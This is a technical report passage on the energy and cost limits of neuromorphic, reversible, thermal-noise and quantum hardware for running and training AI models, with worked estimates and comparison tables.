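The image classifier fits in NorthPole's 224 megabytes of memory, but language models do not. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes running an 8-billion-weight model on 84 chips of 800 square millimeters each, more than one silicon wafer can supply. Each of 28 users gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 360 a second. The KV cache shares the chips' memory with the weights, so doubling the length of the text halves the number of users.

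The six servers holding the 84 NorthPole chips drew 10 kilowatts and generated about 9,550 tokens a second, or about 1 joule per token. The GPU measurement that Vartziotis and colleagues cite for a model of this size works out to 0.066 joules per generated token. That figure may cover only the GPU, and it probably comes from large batches, which make each user wait longer. Even if including the rest of the server tripled the GPU figure, NorthPole would still use about five times as much energy per token.

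| System | Weights | Energy per written token, joules | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Abreu and colleagues) | 370 million | 0.4 | Measured, one request |
| Loihi 2, sparse model (Richter and colleagues) | 370 million | about 0.08 | Projected, one request |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 400 million | 0.7 to 1.2 | Measured, one request |
| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 370 million | about 10 | Measured, one request |
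| NorthPole servers | 8 billion | about 1 | Measured, 28 users |
| GPU figure cited by Vartziotis and colleagues | 8 billion | 0.07 | Measured, probably large batches |

The model in the last row is more than 20 times as large as the one on Loihi 2 but uses about a sixth of the energy per token. The sparse version of the Loihi 2 model, if it works as projected, would only match the GPU's energy per token, despite being much smaller. These figures are imprecise and come from different tests, but the gap is wide enough that large errors would not close it.

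### Newer spiking models and new money

Language models trained to spike have not closed the gap. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) describes a spiking model with 194 million weights that ran four times slower than a similar version of GPT-2 on the same GPU. The paper roughly estimates that the model uses 1.2 to 3 times as much energy per token as GPT-2. Only two of the model's main operations take spikes as inputs, and the rest use ordinary numbers. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that spikes would cut the energy of GPT-2's attention step by 85% in the smallest version but only 65% in the largest, because larger models needed more time steps. Neither paper measures energy savings on neuromorphic hardware. SpikingBrain, a family of models with up to 76 billion weights from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran on ordinary GPUs made by the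 Chinese company MetaX.

A better reason for optimism is that mainstream models are becoming sparser anyway. Scholze and colleagues point to models that activate only a few of their parts for each token and to models with a fixed-size memory state, both of which resemble how neuromorphic chips work. GPU makers can also adapt to such models, so it is unclear how much of an advantage neuromorphic chips would have.

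There are still few commercial products. Intel offers Loihi 2 to members of its research community. SpiNNcloud Systems sells SpiNNaker2, and the largest installation, in Dresden, has 35,000 chips in eight racks. In July 2026 its designers were still developing the software to run large workloads on it. Investors are also backing newer ideas. Naveen Rao, a former Databricks executive, founded Unconventional AI in 2025 to build computers as energy-efficient as the brain. That December the company raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, without having published any measurements of a chip.

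## Can circuits that recover their energy get past the limits of ordinary chips?

Energy-recovering circuits do the same digital arithmetic as ordinary chips, also on ordinary silicon, but return some of the electric charge to the power supply instead of letting it turn into heat. The best-known test chip, from the London start-up Vaire Computing, recovered 29% to 44% of the energy in its test circuits. In principle the share could approach 100%, because no known law of physics sets a minimum energy for a computation that erases nothing. But these circuits recover more energy the slower they run, and slower chips mean more chips are needed to do the same work. At today's prices, the extra chips would cost far more than the electricity they saved.

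### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for every bit it erases:

least heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

The formula can be derived from a box containing a single gas molecule. The molecule represents 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 without knowing its value, which can be done by pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The molecule exerts a pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume, and halving the volume against that pressure takes kT ln 2 of work. The molecule ends up no hotter, so all of that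 work leaves the box as heat.

Ordinary logic routinely erases information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If all four pairs are equally likely, the gate takes in 2 bits and keeps 0.8, and erasing the other 1.2 bits releases at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat.

### How much room ordinary chips have left

Today's chips are nowhere near this limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2023) puts the energy of switching one CMOS gate at 100 attojoules to 100 femtojoules, or 35,000 to 35 million times the limit. The often-quoted figure of "more than a thousand times", used for instance by Fanatical Futurist (2025), is true but greatly understates the gap on these figures.

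Some of the gap has to remain, because heat makes stored bits flip at random. The chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT) for a bit held with energy E. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock ticks a second, so if a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. At 40 kT per bit, it would make about 60 errors a second, and at 60 kT, one every three months. Reliable digital logic therefore needs nearly a hundred times the Landauer limit.

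Wires add much more. Ho and colleagues infer that an H100 has to charge about 240 nanometers of wire for each transistor that switches. Charging and discharging that wire at 0.7 volts loses about 24 attojoules, which is 8,000 times the Landauer limit even if the transistor itself uses no energy. The capacitance of a given length of wire has barely changed in 15 years.

To estimate the best that CMOS could ever do, Ho and colleagues added the two losses:

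energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per transistor switch, N the number of transistors that switch in one 4-bit operation, c the capacitance per unit length of wire, L the length of wire per transistor, and V the supply voltage. They chose a plausible range for each quantity and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges.

| Quantity | Today | Range at the limit of CMOS |
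|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q), attojoules | 100 or more | 0.03 to 1 |
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation (N) | about 300, with a GPU's overhead | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (c), picofarads per centimeter | 2 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Wire per transistor (L), nanometers | 240 | 12.5 to 190 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS limit is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, or 4,700 TOPS/W at 4 bits. They compare this with the H100's 16-bit efficiency by assuming that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, and conclude that CMOS can improve about 207-fold. Compared directly with the 4-bit rating of Nvidia's newer B300, the limit allows a gain of about 370-fold. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, which has a standard deviation of a factor of five, so the gain could plausibly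 be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

If efficiency keeps rising 29% to 40% a year, a 207-fold gain would take 16 to 21 years from the H100's release in 2022, so ordinary chips would reach their limit around 2038 to 2043. With the wider range, they could reach it as early as 2033 or as late as 2049.

Newer manufacturing uses up this headroom without adding to it. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM announced a process below one nanometer that stacks transistors vertically and is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2-nanometer process of 2021. Denser stacking shortens the wires, but Ho and colleagues already allowed for this in their wide range of wire lengths, so IBM's result is no reason to raise the ceiling. A 70% gain over five years is only 11% a year. For chips to keep improving by 29% or more a year, most of the gain has to come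 from better designs and shorter number formats.

Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies only to chips that discard their charge at every switch. It does not cover circuits that recover the charge, or analog and in-memory computing.

### Computing without erasing

A chip that never erased data would avoid the minimum heat that erasure must produce, known as the Landauer limit. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), Landauer considered this approach but gave up on it because the machine would have to record every step, and the records would soon fill its memory.

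The logic itself is easy to build from reversible gates, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* describes the Fredkin gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. If the first input is 1, the gate swaps the other two. If it is 0, all three pass through unchanged. Setting the third input to 0 turns the gate into an AND gate:

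| Inputs a, b, 0 | Outputs | Third output (a AND b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

All four output rows differ, so no information is lost, and feeding the outputs through a second Fredkin gate restores the inputs. But the gate also produces two extra outputs, which would pile up over a long calculation. Such a gate avoids the heat of erasure, but current still meets resistance in its wires, so ACM Ubiquity's claim that it "consumes no energy" is too strong.

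In 1973, Charles Bennett found a way to clear a computation's intermediate results without erasing them. The computer runs the calculation forward and keeps them all. It copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing, and then runs the calculation backward until every intermediate result has returned to its starting value, leaving only the input and the answer. Any computation can use this method, but it takes about twice as many steps and enough memory to hold the intermediate results until they are cleared.

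In 1989 Bennett showed how to trade some of that memory for time. Suppose a program splits a calculation into eight equal segments and saves a checkpoint after each. The simple method runs 16 segments, eight forward and eight back, and holds eight checkpoints at its peak. Bennett's method undoes early checkpoints as soon as later ones no longer need them, then rebuilds them when it has to undo the later ones. It runs 27 segments and holds at most four checkpoints at once.

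Multiply-accumulate, the main operation in AI, is already close to reversible. A chip that still holds the weight and the input can undo it by subtracting their product from the running total. Rounding the total erases information, and so does the simple function applied after each grid of weights. The multiplier's circuits also leave partial results that need clearing. Still, an AI chip would need much less extra bookkeeping to run reversibly than a general-purpose chip would.

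### Charging slowly

Avoiding erasure would save almost no energy on a chip that loses 35,000 times the Landauer limit each time it switches. The larger loss comes from the way chips move charge, and reducing it requires a different power supply.

A wire or transistor input behaves like a small capacitor C. To store a 1, an ordinary chip connects it to a fixed supply voltage V, and a charge of CV flows in. The supply delivers CV² of energy. Half is stored in the capacitor, and the other half turns into heat in the switch, whatever its resistance R. When the chip later connects the capacitor to ground, the stored half turns into heat too.

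Now suppose the supply voltage rises gradually over a time T much longer than RC, the time constant of the circuit. The capacitor's voltage follows just behind the supply's, and a steady current I = CV/T flows. The heat is:

I² × R × T = (CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

Adiabatic charging raises the supply voltage gradually to V over a time T. In a circuit with resistance R and capacitance C, it loses 2RC/T of the ½CV² lost in abrupt charging, so a ramp lasting 20 times RC loses a tenth as much, and one lasting 200 times RC loses a hundredth. When the supply voltage falls again, equally slowly, the charge flows back into the supply.

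The supply has to store the returned energy and send it out again on the next cycle. Designers use a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth between a coil and the capacitors of the logic. In Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, the supply voltage follows a trapezoid, rising and falling gradually instead of in sudden steps.

Slow charging is also why such chips need reversible logic. To drain a capacitor slowly, the circuit has to connect it to a supply at the same voltage, which requires information about whether the capacitor holds a 0 or a 1. An ordinary gate overwrites that information, while reversible logic keeps it until the charge has returned to the supply.

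Running more slowly saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak a little current all the time. Suppose that running n times slower divides the switching energy per operation by n and multiplies the leakage energy per operation by n. If leakage starts at 2% of the switching energy, the total is lowest at about a sevenfold slowdown, which cuts it by a factor of 3.6. Ho and colleagues also cite much lower leakage for newer transistor designs, about 10 milliwatts for a chip the size of the H100. At that level, the best slowdown would be about 260-fold and would cut the total by a factor of about 130.

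### When running slowly pays

Michael Frank, who worked on reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s and is now at Vaire, and Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder and technology chief, think AI is the best market for reversible chips. AI workloads split easily across many chips, so an operator can make up for slower chips by using more of them. In *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, Von Hippel (2025) reports Earley's calculation that a chip running at half the clock speed draws a quarter of the power, because each operation takes half the energy and the chip does half as many per second. Twice as many chips would then do the original amount of work on half the electricity.

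Whether this saves money depends on what the extra chips cost. Let K be the cost of the chips for a given output at full speed, and E the cost of their electricity. At a slowdown of n, the bill is:

cost = K × n + E / n

This is less than K + E only if n is smaller than E/K. So running ten times slower saves money only if the electricity to run a chip at full speed costs more than ten times as much as the chip.

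Today, an accelerator costs far more than its electricity. In the earlier example, the accelerator costs about $32,000 and its electricity over four years costs $3,400, so E/K is about 0.1 and no amount of slowing down would save money. Even counting the building, power equipment and cooling as part of the price of electricity, E/K is about 0.8 (34% for electricity against 45% for the accelerator).

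The case for reversible computing is strongest for a chipmaker, which can add silicon at cost. The logic die in Nvidia's B200 costs under $960 to make, so the ratio of electricity cost to silicon cost (E/K) would be about 3.5. The best slowdown would then be 1.9-fold, saving about $750 if all the chip's power went into its logic. That is 2% of the combined price of the accelerator and its electricity.

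If a site cannot get more power, halving the energy per operation would let it produce twice the output from the power it has. But each chip would run at half speed, so the site would need four times as many chips. On the earlier breakdown, with network and other server hardware growing only as fast as output, the cost per token would rise by about 28%. A company with no other way to expand might accept the higher cost.

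The balance could shift toward reversible chips if ordinary chips reach their energy limit but keep getting cheaper to make. At 30% a year, falling chip prices would raise E/K from 0.1 to 1 in about nine years. Reversible chips therefore look like a possible successor to CMOS once it stops becoming more energy-efficient, perhaps in the 2040s.

Cooler chips might also save money in other ways. Engineers could stack them in many layers without overheating, which would shorten the wires that carry data. Vaire makes this a central part of its case. But manufacturing the stacked silicon still costs money. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News in *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that packing the chips closely can make up for their slowness but raises the cost.

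### What the prototypes have recovered

Frank's group at MIT built working reversible chips in the 1990s, but none saved energy in practical use, and funding ran out while ordinary chips were improving quickly. A modest form of energy recovery reached the market in AMD's Piledriver processors of 2012, which used a resonant clock to recycle the energy of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) credits this clock with cutting the processors' energy use by 24%, but that figure probably applies to the clock network alone.

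A group at the University of Edinburgh has built a complete neural network that uses slow charging. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes a 130-nanometer chip with 16 neurons that classifies images of 8 × 8 black or white pixels as arrows pointing up, down, left or right. The chip is partly analog, and its weights are the sizes of tiny capacitors fixed in the factory, so it can run only one network. Across five chips and 4,078 images, it classified more than 95% correctly, within 2.2 percentage points of the software version.

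The Edinburgh chip used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent design with ordinary charging. That baseline appears to come from simulation. The measurement covers the supply that drives the weights but not the separate supply for the circuits that determine each neuron's output. The chip ran at one megahertz, about 1,800 times slower than an H100, and its power clocks were on a separate circuit board.

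Vaire put the resonator and the reversible logic on the same piece of silicon, which Frank says nobody had done before. Its Ice River chip, made with a 22-nanometer process, ran at 500 megahertz. Vaire measures success by a recovery factor, the energy that drives the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, and the share of energy recovered is 1 − 1/factor.

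| Test or claim | Recovery factor | Share of energy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ice River, adder | 1.41 | 29% |
| Ice River, array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44% |
| Simulation before the chip arrived | 2 | 50% |
| Resonator that Vaire expects to build later | about 3,300 | 99.97% |

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports the two measured factors. The factor for the adder agrees with Science News, which reports that the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation in an August 2025 test. The 50% in early news reports came from simulation, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. When Kahn (2025) covered Vaire's claims in May, nobody outside the company had verified them.

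The adder's result matters more for AI, since an array of capacitors does no computation. Earley told Clarke that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and had kept the logic simple and unoptimized, so later chips should do better. But Vaire also wants to raise the speed from 500 megahertz to one gigahertz, which would double the resistive loss by the formula for slow charging. Most of the loss is probably in the resonator and the circuits that drive it. At 500 megahertz, a ramp can last half a nanosecond, which should be many times the RC of a small gate, so the formula alone would predict a recovery factor well above 2.

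Earley has spoken of a 4,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency over 10 to 15 years, according to Boing Boing (2025), citing an IEEE Spectrum article. Reaching that from the adder's 1.41-fold improvement would take a further gain of about 2,800-fold, or 70% to 120% a year. If Vaire managed it, its chips would be about 20 times more efficient than the central estimate of what CMOS can ever reach. Even then, price-performance would improve by little more than the 1.1 times that free electricity would bring.

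Vaire's schedule has also been ambitious. According to BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip* (2025), chief executive Rodolfo Rosini said in 2024 that the company was aiming for full-scale production by 2027. Von Hippel gives 2027 or 2028 for a competitive chip. Clarke reports that a second test chip would focus on the logic. By November 2026, Vaire's website listed several press features from that year but no measurements from a new chip, and t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) noted in September that further demonstrators still had to follow. Erik DeBenedictis, head of the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead.

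*Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that comes much closer to the Landauer limit. Flipping it takes an estimated five times the minimum energy, a claimed million-fold improvement on today's chips. The device works at −269°C, where the Landauer limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules to remove each joule of heat, which exactly cancels the gain from the cold. Counting the refrigerator cuts the million-fold advantage to 14,000-fold at best, and real refrigerators need several times more energy than a perfect one. The device is also a single bit of memory, with no logic around it.

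### Chips that use thermal noise

Other start-ups want to compute with thermal noise. Some AI methods need huge numbers of random samples. Ordinary chips have to calculate these, but a circuit running on very little energy fluctuates at random by itself, and designers can set the probability that it outputs a 1. Normal Computing has built a circuit board with eight coupled cells that drew samples from bell-shaped distributions and inverted an 8 × 8 matrix, and in 2025 it announced its first chip. Extropic has measured a transistor circuit that generates random bits. In 2025 its researchers used a model of a full machine to calculate that the machine could generate small pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. This is a projection for a toy problem, and the saving would not carry over to today's language models, which draw only about one random sample per token.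 The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example does 140 billion arithmetic operations for each sample, so generating the samples with no energy would save almost nothing. To benefit from Extropic's approach, developers would have to adopt a different kind of model that computes mostly by sampling.

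## Could quantum computers speed up AI training or inference?

Analog, optical and energy-recovering chips would do roughly the same work as a GPU with less energy. A quantum computer would do each operation billions of times more slowly than a GPU, so it could be faster overall only on problems where it needs vastly fewer operations. Researchers have proposed several ways to turn AI into such a problem, but none yet offers a speed-up that developers could use. In the most detailed estimate for training a neural network, a quantum computer breaks even only above 10^20 weights, more than a billion times as many as in the 70-billion-weight model used as an example earlier.

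### Qubits, interference and error correction

A qubit has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, and the chance of measuring either value is the square of its amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative, which makes interference possible. If two paths through a calculation lead to the same answer with amplitudes of +0.5 and −0.5, they cancel and that answer never appears. If both are +0.5, they add to 1 and the answer appears every time.

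A group of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, so 30 qubits have about a billion. But measuring the qubits gives only 30 ordinary bits and destroys the rest of the information. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems.

Heat and vibration easily disturb qubits, so error correction spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and keeps checking them for errors, as Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* explains. This slows the machine. The usual bottleneck is the Toffoli gate, the quantum counterpart of an AND gate, because each one uses up specially prepared qubits. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimate that a Toffoli gate would take 170 microseconds on the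 superconducting circuits that their employer, Google, builds, and about 17 milliseconds on trapped ions. A silicon gate takes well under a nanosecond.

Few specialists expect quantum computers to catch up with ordinary ones in the speed of elementary operations. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, they are unlikely ever to run these operations faster, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer of them.

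### Doing the arithmetic directly

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared a chip like Nvidia's A100 with a quantum computer that might exist decades from now. They assumed the quantum computer had 10,000 logical qubits and a gate time of 10 microseconds, and ignored several of its overheads.

| | A100-class chip | Future quantum computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
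| 16-bit multiplications per second | 195 trillion | 10,500 | 19 billion |
| Data in and out, gigabits per second | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

At these rates, the 70 billion multiplications behind one token of the 70-billion-weight model would take the quantum computer 77 days. Just reading in the weights once, at 16 bits each, would take 19 minutes. Matching the arithmetic of one A100 would take 19 billion quantum computers, which would cost $19 billion even at a dollar each.

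Matrix-vector multiplications are a bad fit for quantum computers because they apply a simple calculation to each piece of a huge amount of stored data. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will suit large calculations on small amounts of data. Every serious proposal for using quantum computers in AI tries to avoid most of these multiplications.

### Searching with Grover's algorithm

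In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method for searching through candidates when the only way to recognize the right one is to test it. With four candidates, each starts with an amplitude of 0.5. One test flips the sign of the right one, giving 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with an average of 0.25. The method then reflects every amplitude about that average, so each 0.5 becomes 0 and the −0.5 becomes 1. A measurement gives the right answer with certainty after a single test.

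For N candidates, the method needs about √N tests instead of about N. This is a quadratic speed-up. To find how long a search must be before it pays off, let Rc be the number of tests per second on the ordinary computer and Rq the number on the quantum computer. The ordinary search takes N / Rc seconds and the quantum search takes √N / Rq. They are equal when √N = Rc / Rq, so the quantum computer wins only on runs longer than:

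crossover time = Rc / Rq²

If Rc is 10^12 and Rq is 10^3, the crossover is at 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, for a search through 10^18 candidates. If the ordinary computer has a thousand times as many chips, Rc is 10^15 and the crossover moves to about 32 years.

Babbush and colleagues use the same formula, written in terms of the time per test, and extend it to larger speed-ups. With a quartic speed-up, where the number of tests the ordinary computer needs is the fourth power of the number the quantum computer needs, the crossover time is (1/Rq) × (Rc/Rq)^(1/3). The first two rows of the table use the round numbers above, and the rest come from the Babbush study. Simulated annealing is a common way to find good solutions by making random changes.

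| Task | Rc, per second | Rq, per second | Crossover, quadratic | Crossover, quartic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 10^12 | 1,000 | 12 days | 1 second |
| Round numbers, 1,000 times the chips | 10^15 | 1,000 | 32 years | 10 seconds |
| Test with 100 Toffoli gates, one processor core | 3 × 10^7 | 59 | 2.4 hours | 1.4 seconds |
| Same, a million times faster by parallel computing | 3 × 10^13 | 59 | 280 years | 2.3 minutes |
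| Simulated annealing, one core | 1.4 × 10^8 | 2.3 | 320 days | 2.9 minutes |
| Same, a million times faster by parallel computing | 1.4 × 10^14 | 2.3 | 880,000 years | 4.9 hours |

The round numbers favor the quantum computer. A thousand tests a second leaves time for only six Toffoli gates per test at 170 microseconds per gate, or a hundred at the 10 microseconds that Hoefler and colleagues assume. Because the formula squares Rq, slow gates greatly lengthen the crossover time. On trapped ions, the 2.4 hours in the third row would become nearly three years.

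Hoefler and colleagues calculated how much computation each test could involve if a quantum computer had to beat a classical one within about two weeks. Against a specialized chip, a quadratic speed-up allows only 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication per test, while a quartic speed-up allows 2.8 million. The small image classifier that IBM loaded onto its Hermes chip has 4.1 million weights, so running it once would exceed even the quartic limit. Hoefler and colleagues list many current approaches to machine-learning training among the applications where quantum computers are unlikely to offer a practical advantage.

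Later studies have mostly agreed. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites analyses of search and code-breaking in which quadratic speed-ups stay impractical once error correction is included, and reaches the same result for Bitcoin mining. The best counterexample comes from *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025), which studies an optimization method with a somewhat better than quadratic speed-up. With the improvements in error correction anticipated in the study, a quantum computer with 8.88 million physical qubits could overtake a classical one after 2.94 hours. A quadratic speed-up could also become useful if Toffoli gates ran a thousand times faster, though Babbush and colleagues think that would take a significant breakthrough.

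AI developers do search for things, such as the best learning rate, which is the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. *Hybrid Quantum Selection of Learning Rates in Language-Model Training* (2026) proposes a partly quantum method for choosing it. But testing a learning rate properly means training a model for a while, which takes far more than 2.8 million multiplications. An approximate test that needs less computation would suit the quantum computer better, but ordinary chips would also run it very quickly.

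### Solving linear systems

The most influential algorithm in quantum machine learning is HHL, named after Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd, who invented it in 2008. Like the Peking University analog chip, it solves the equation Ax = b, where A is a known grid of numbers, b is a known list and x is the list to be found. Fitting a simple statistical model to data often requires solving such an equation. *Quantum Machine Learning* (2016), a review of the field, gives the number of steps as about (log N)² for N unknowns, compared with N log N for the best ordinary method. With a billion unknowns, that is about 900 steps instead of 30 billion.

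This is an exponential speed-up, large enough to make up for slow gates. But in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out four conditions that a real problem has to meet, and failing any one of them can eliminate the advantage.

First, the machine must load b quickly. Writing a billion stored numbers into a quantum state one at a time takes a billion steps, which is more than HHL is supposed to need. A quantum memory that could read all the entries at once would help, but only if the entries are fairly similar in size or the memory also holds extra information about the large ones.

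Second, the machine must be able to apply A quickly. This is possible if A is sparse, meaning that each row has only a few nonzero entries, but the weight matrices of ordinary neural networks are dense.

The third condition is that A must have a small condition number. This number is the ratio between A's largest and smallest eigenvalues, and it indicates how much a small error in b can change x. HHL's running time rises nearly in proportion to it, so the advantage shrinks or disappears if the condition number grows with the size of the problem, as it can in practice.

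Finally, the user must need only limited information about x. HHL produces a quantum state whose amplitudes encode x, and a measurement reveals only a little about x, such as where the very large entries are. Learning one particular entry generally takes about as many repetitions as there are unknowns, which is a billion in the example.

Some problems may meet all four conditions. Aaronson describes one attempt to find such a problem, which calculates how radio waves scatter off a smooth object. The quantum computer could work out the entries of A from a formula instead of loading them. Harrow and his co-authors also proved that any quantum algorithm can be rewritten as a linear system for HHL to solve, so HHL must have an advantage over classical computers on some systems if quantum computers have one. Those systems are very artificial, though.

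### How ordinary algorithms caught up

The restrictions that make a problem easy for a quantum computer can also make it easy for an ordinary one. Aaronson gives the example of a 2013 quantum algorithm that decides which of two groups a data point belongs to. The algorithm needs data with entries of fairly similar size, and on such data an ordinary computer can get the same answer by random sampling. For an error of ε, the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε on the quantum computer and 1/ε² on the ordinary one. At an error of 1%, the supposed exponential speed-up becomes a factor of about 100, before allowing for slow quantum gates.

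A more famous case involves recommendation systems, which companies such as Netflix use to predict what customers will like from a huge table of users and products. In March 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for this whose running time grew only with the logarithm of the table's size, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024). It looked like one of the best examples of a quantum speed-up for a practical learning task until July 2018, when Ewin Tang, a student whom Aaronson had introduced to the problem, published *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018), which achieves the same kind of scaling on an ordinary computer.

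Tang's idea was to give an ordinary computer the same data structure that the quantum algorithm assumes, a tree of partial sums that stores the table. The tree lets a quantum computer prepare its quantum states quickly. It also lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with large entries more likely, which gives much the same result as measuring the quantum state. When a few underlying tastes explain most of the table, a modest number of these samples is enough for a good recommendation. Researchers now call this kind of result dequantization.

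Dequantization has not removed every quantum advantage. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) puts the remaining gap at a fourth power and argues that it is tight. By the crossover table, a quartic speedup could still be useful if the data can be loaded into the machine fast enough. Tang's method depends on the data table having a simple underlying structure. It doesn't cover the sparse systems that HHL was designed for, which the main proposal for training large models relies on.

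### Quantum circuits as learning models

Another approach replaces part of a neural network with a quantum circuit whose gates have adjustable angles, which serve as the weights. A computer encodes the input in the qubits, runs and measures the circuit many times, and adjusts the angles to reduce the network's error. Such circuits can run on today's small quantum computers without error correction.

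Many proposals now apply quantum computing to language models. *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) replaces transformer blocks with quantum modules in a model with 30 billion weights, and its team had access to an IBM Heron processor. Other proposals use quantum circuits to adapt a trained model to a new task or to train a small model to imitate a large one.

The case that these circuits make computation cheaper is weak, whatever their effect on accuracy. The rest of the model still runs on GPUs, so if one of 50 blocks became free, the saving would be at most 2%. One GPU can also simulate a small circuit exactly, since it can store the billion amplitudes of 30 qubits. A circuit too big to simulate would need more reliable qubits than most machines have.

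Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make a similar criticism of their own field in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*. They note that methods for near-term quantum computers often lack any theoretical reason to expect an advantage. Rigorous proofs of large speed-ups exist for error-corrected machines, but they cover highly structured problems far from current AI, or use quantum states as the training data.

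### Training a large model with a quantum solver

Liu and colleagues proposed a way to use HHL for training itself. Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each step depends nonlinearly on the last one, but HHL can solve only linear systems.

To get around this, they treat powers of the weights as separate unknowns. If the next value of a weight u depends on u and u², they call u² a new variable v and write an equation for v too. That equation involves u³, so they add a variable for that, and stop after a few powers. This gives a much larger but linear system that describes all the training steps at once. For 1,000 weights, three powers and 100 steps, it has about 100 billion unknowns, which a quantum computer can encode in 37 qubits.

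The running time then grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. But the model must be sparse, and its training must be dissipative, meaning that small errors die out instead of growing. Liu and colleagues tested these conditions on ordinary computers, using image classifiers with 7 million and 103 million weights after pruning away all but the largest 10%. Errors died out early in training but later grew exponentially. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest reading the weights out every 100 steps and loading them back in, which loses some accuracy. They claim an advantage over ordinary gradient descent, not over every possible way of training.

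Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, estimated how long this would take. They calculated the break-even point three times, including more of the process each time, for a result with just 100 nonzero weights.

| What the estimate includes | Ordinary rival | Break-even size, weights | Running time at break-even |
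|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum solver alone | Ordinary solver for the same linear system | about 10^3 | about 10^9 seconds (30 years) |
| Also loading the data and reading out the result | Same | about 10^6 | about 10^19 seconds (300 billion years) |
| Also computing the gradients | Ordinary training | over 10^20 | over 10^19 seconds |

The advantage in the first row is over a method that nobody would use. By Wolf and colleagues' formula, ordinary training of a model with 1,000 weights would take about three minutes for the same 100 steps, even on the slow processor they assume.

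Reading out the result causes the increase in the second row. Each measurement destroys the quantum state, so the solver has to run again for the next one. Recovering 100 weights to within 1% takes about ten billion runs, and ten billion quantum computers running in parallel would still need about 30 years. The number of runs grows with the cube of the number of weights. When Wolf and colleagues kept 10% of the weights, as Liu and colleagues had done in their tests, the full quantum process did not break even with classical computing at any size.

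The third row includes the gradient that an ordinary computer still has to calculate at the start of each set of 100 steps. Even if the quantum part took no time, the process would therefore save at most 99 of every 100 gradients. That hundredfold gain would be well above the 14-fold bar for a jump, but it would require a free and instantaneous solver and produce a model with almost no weights left.

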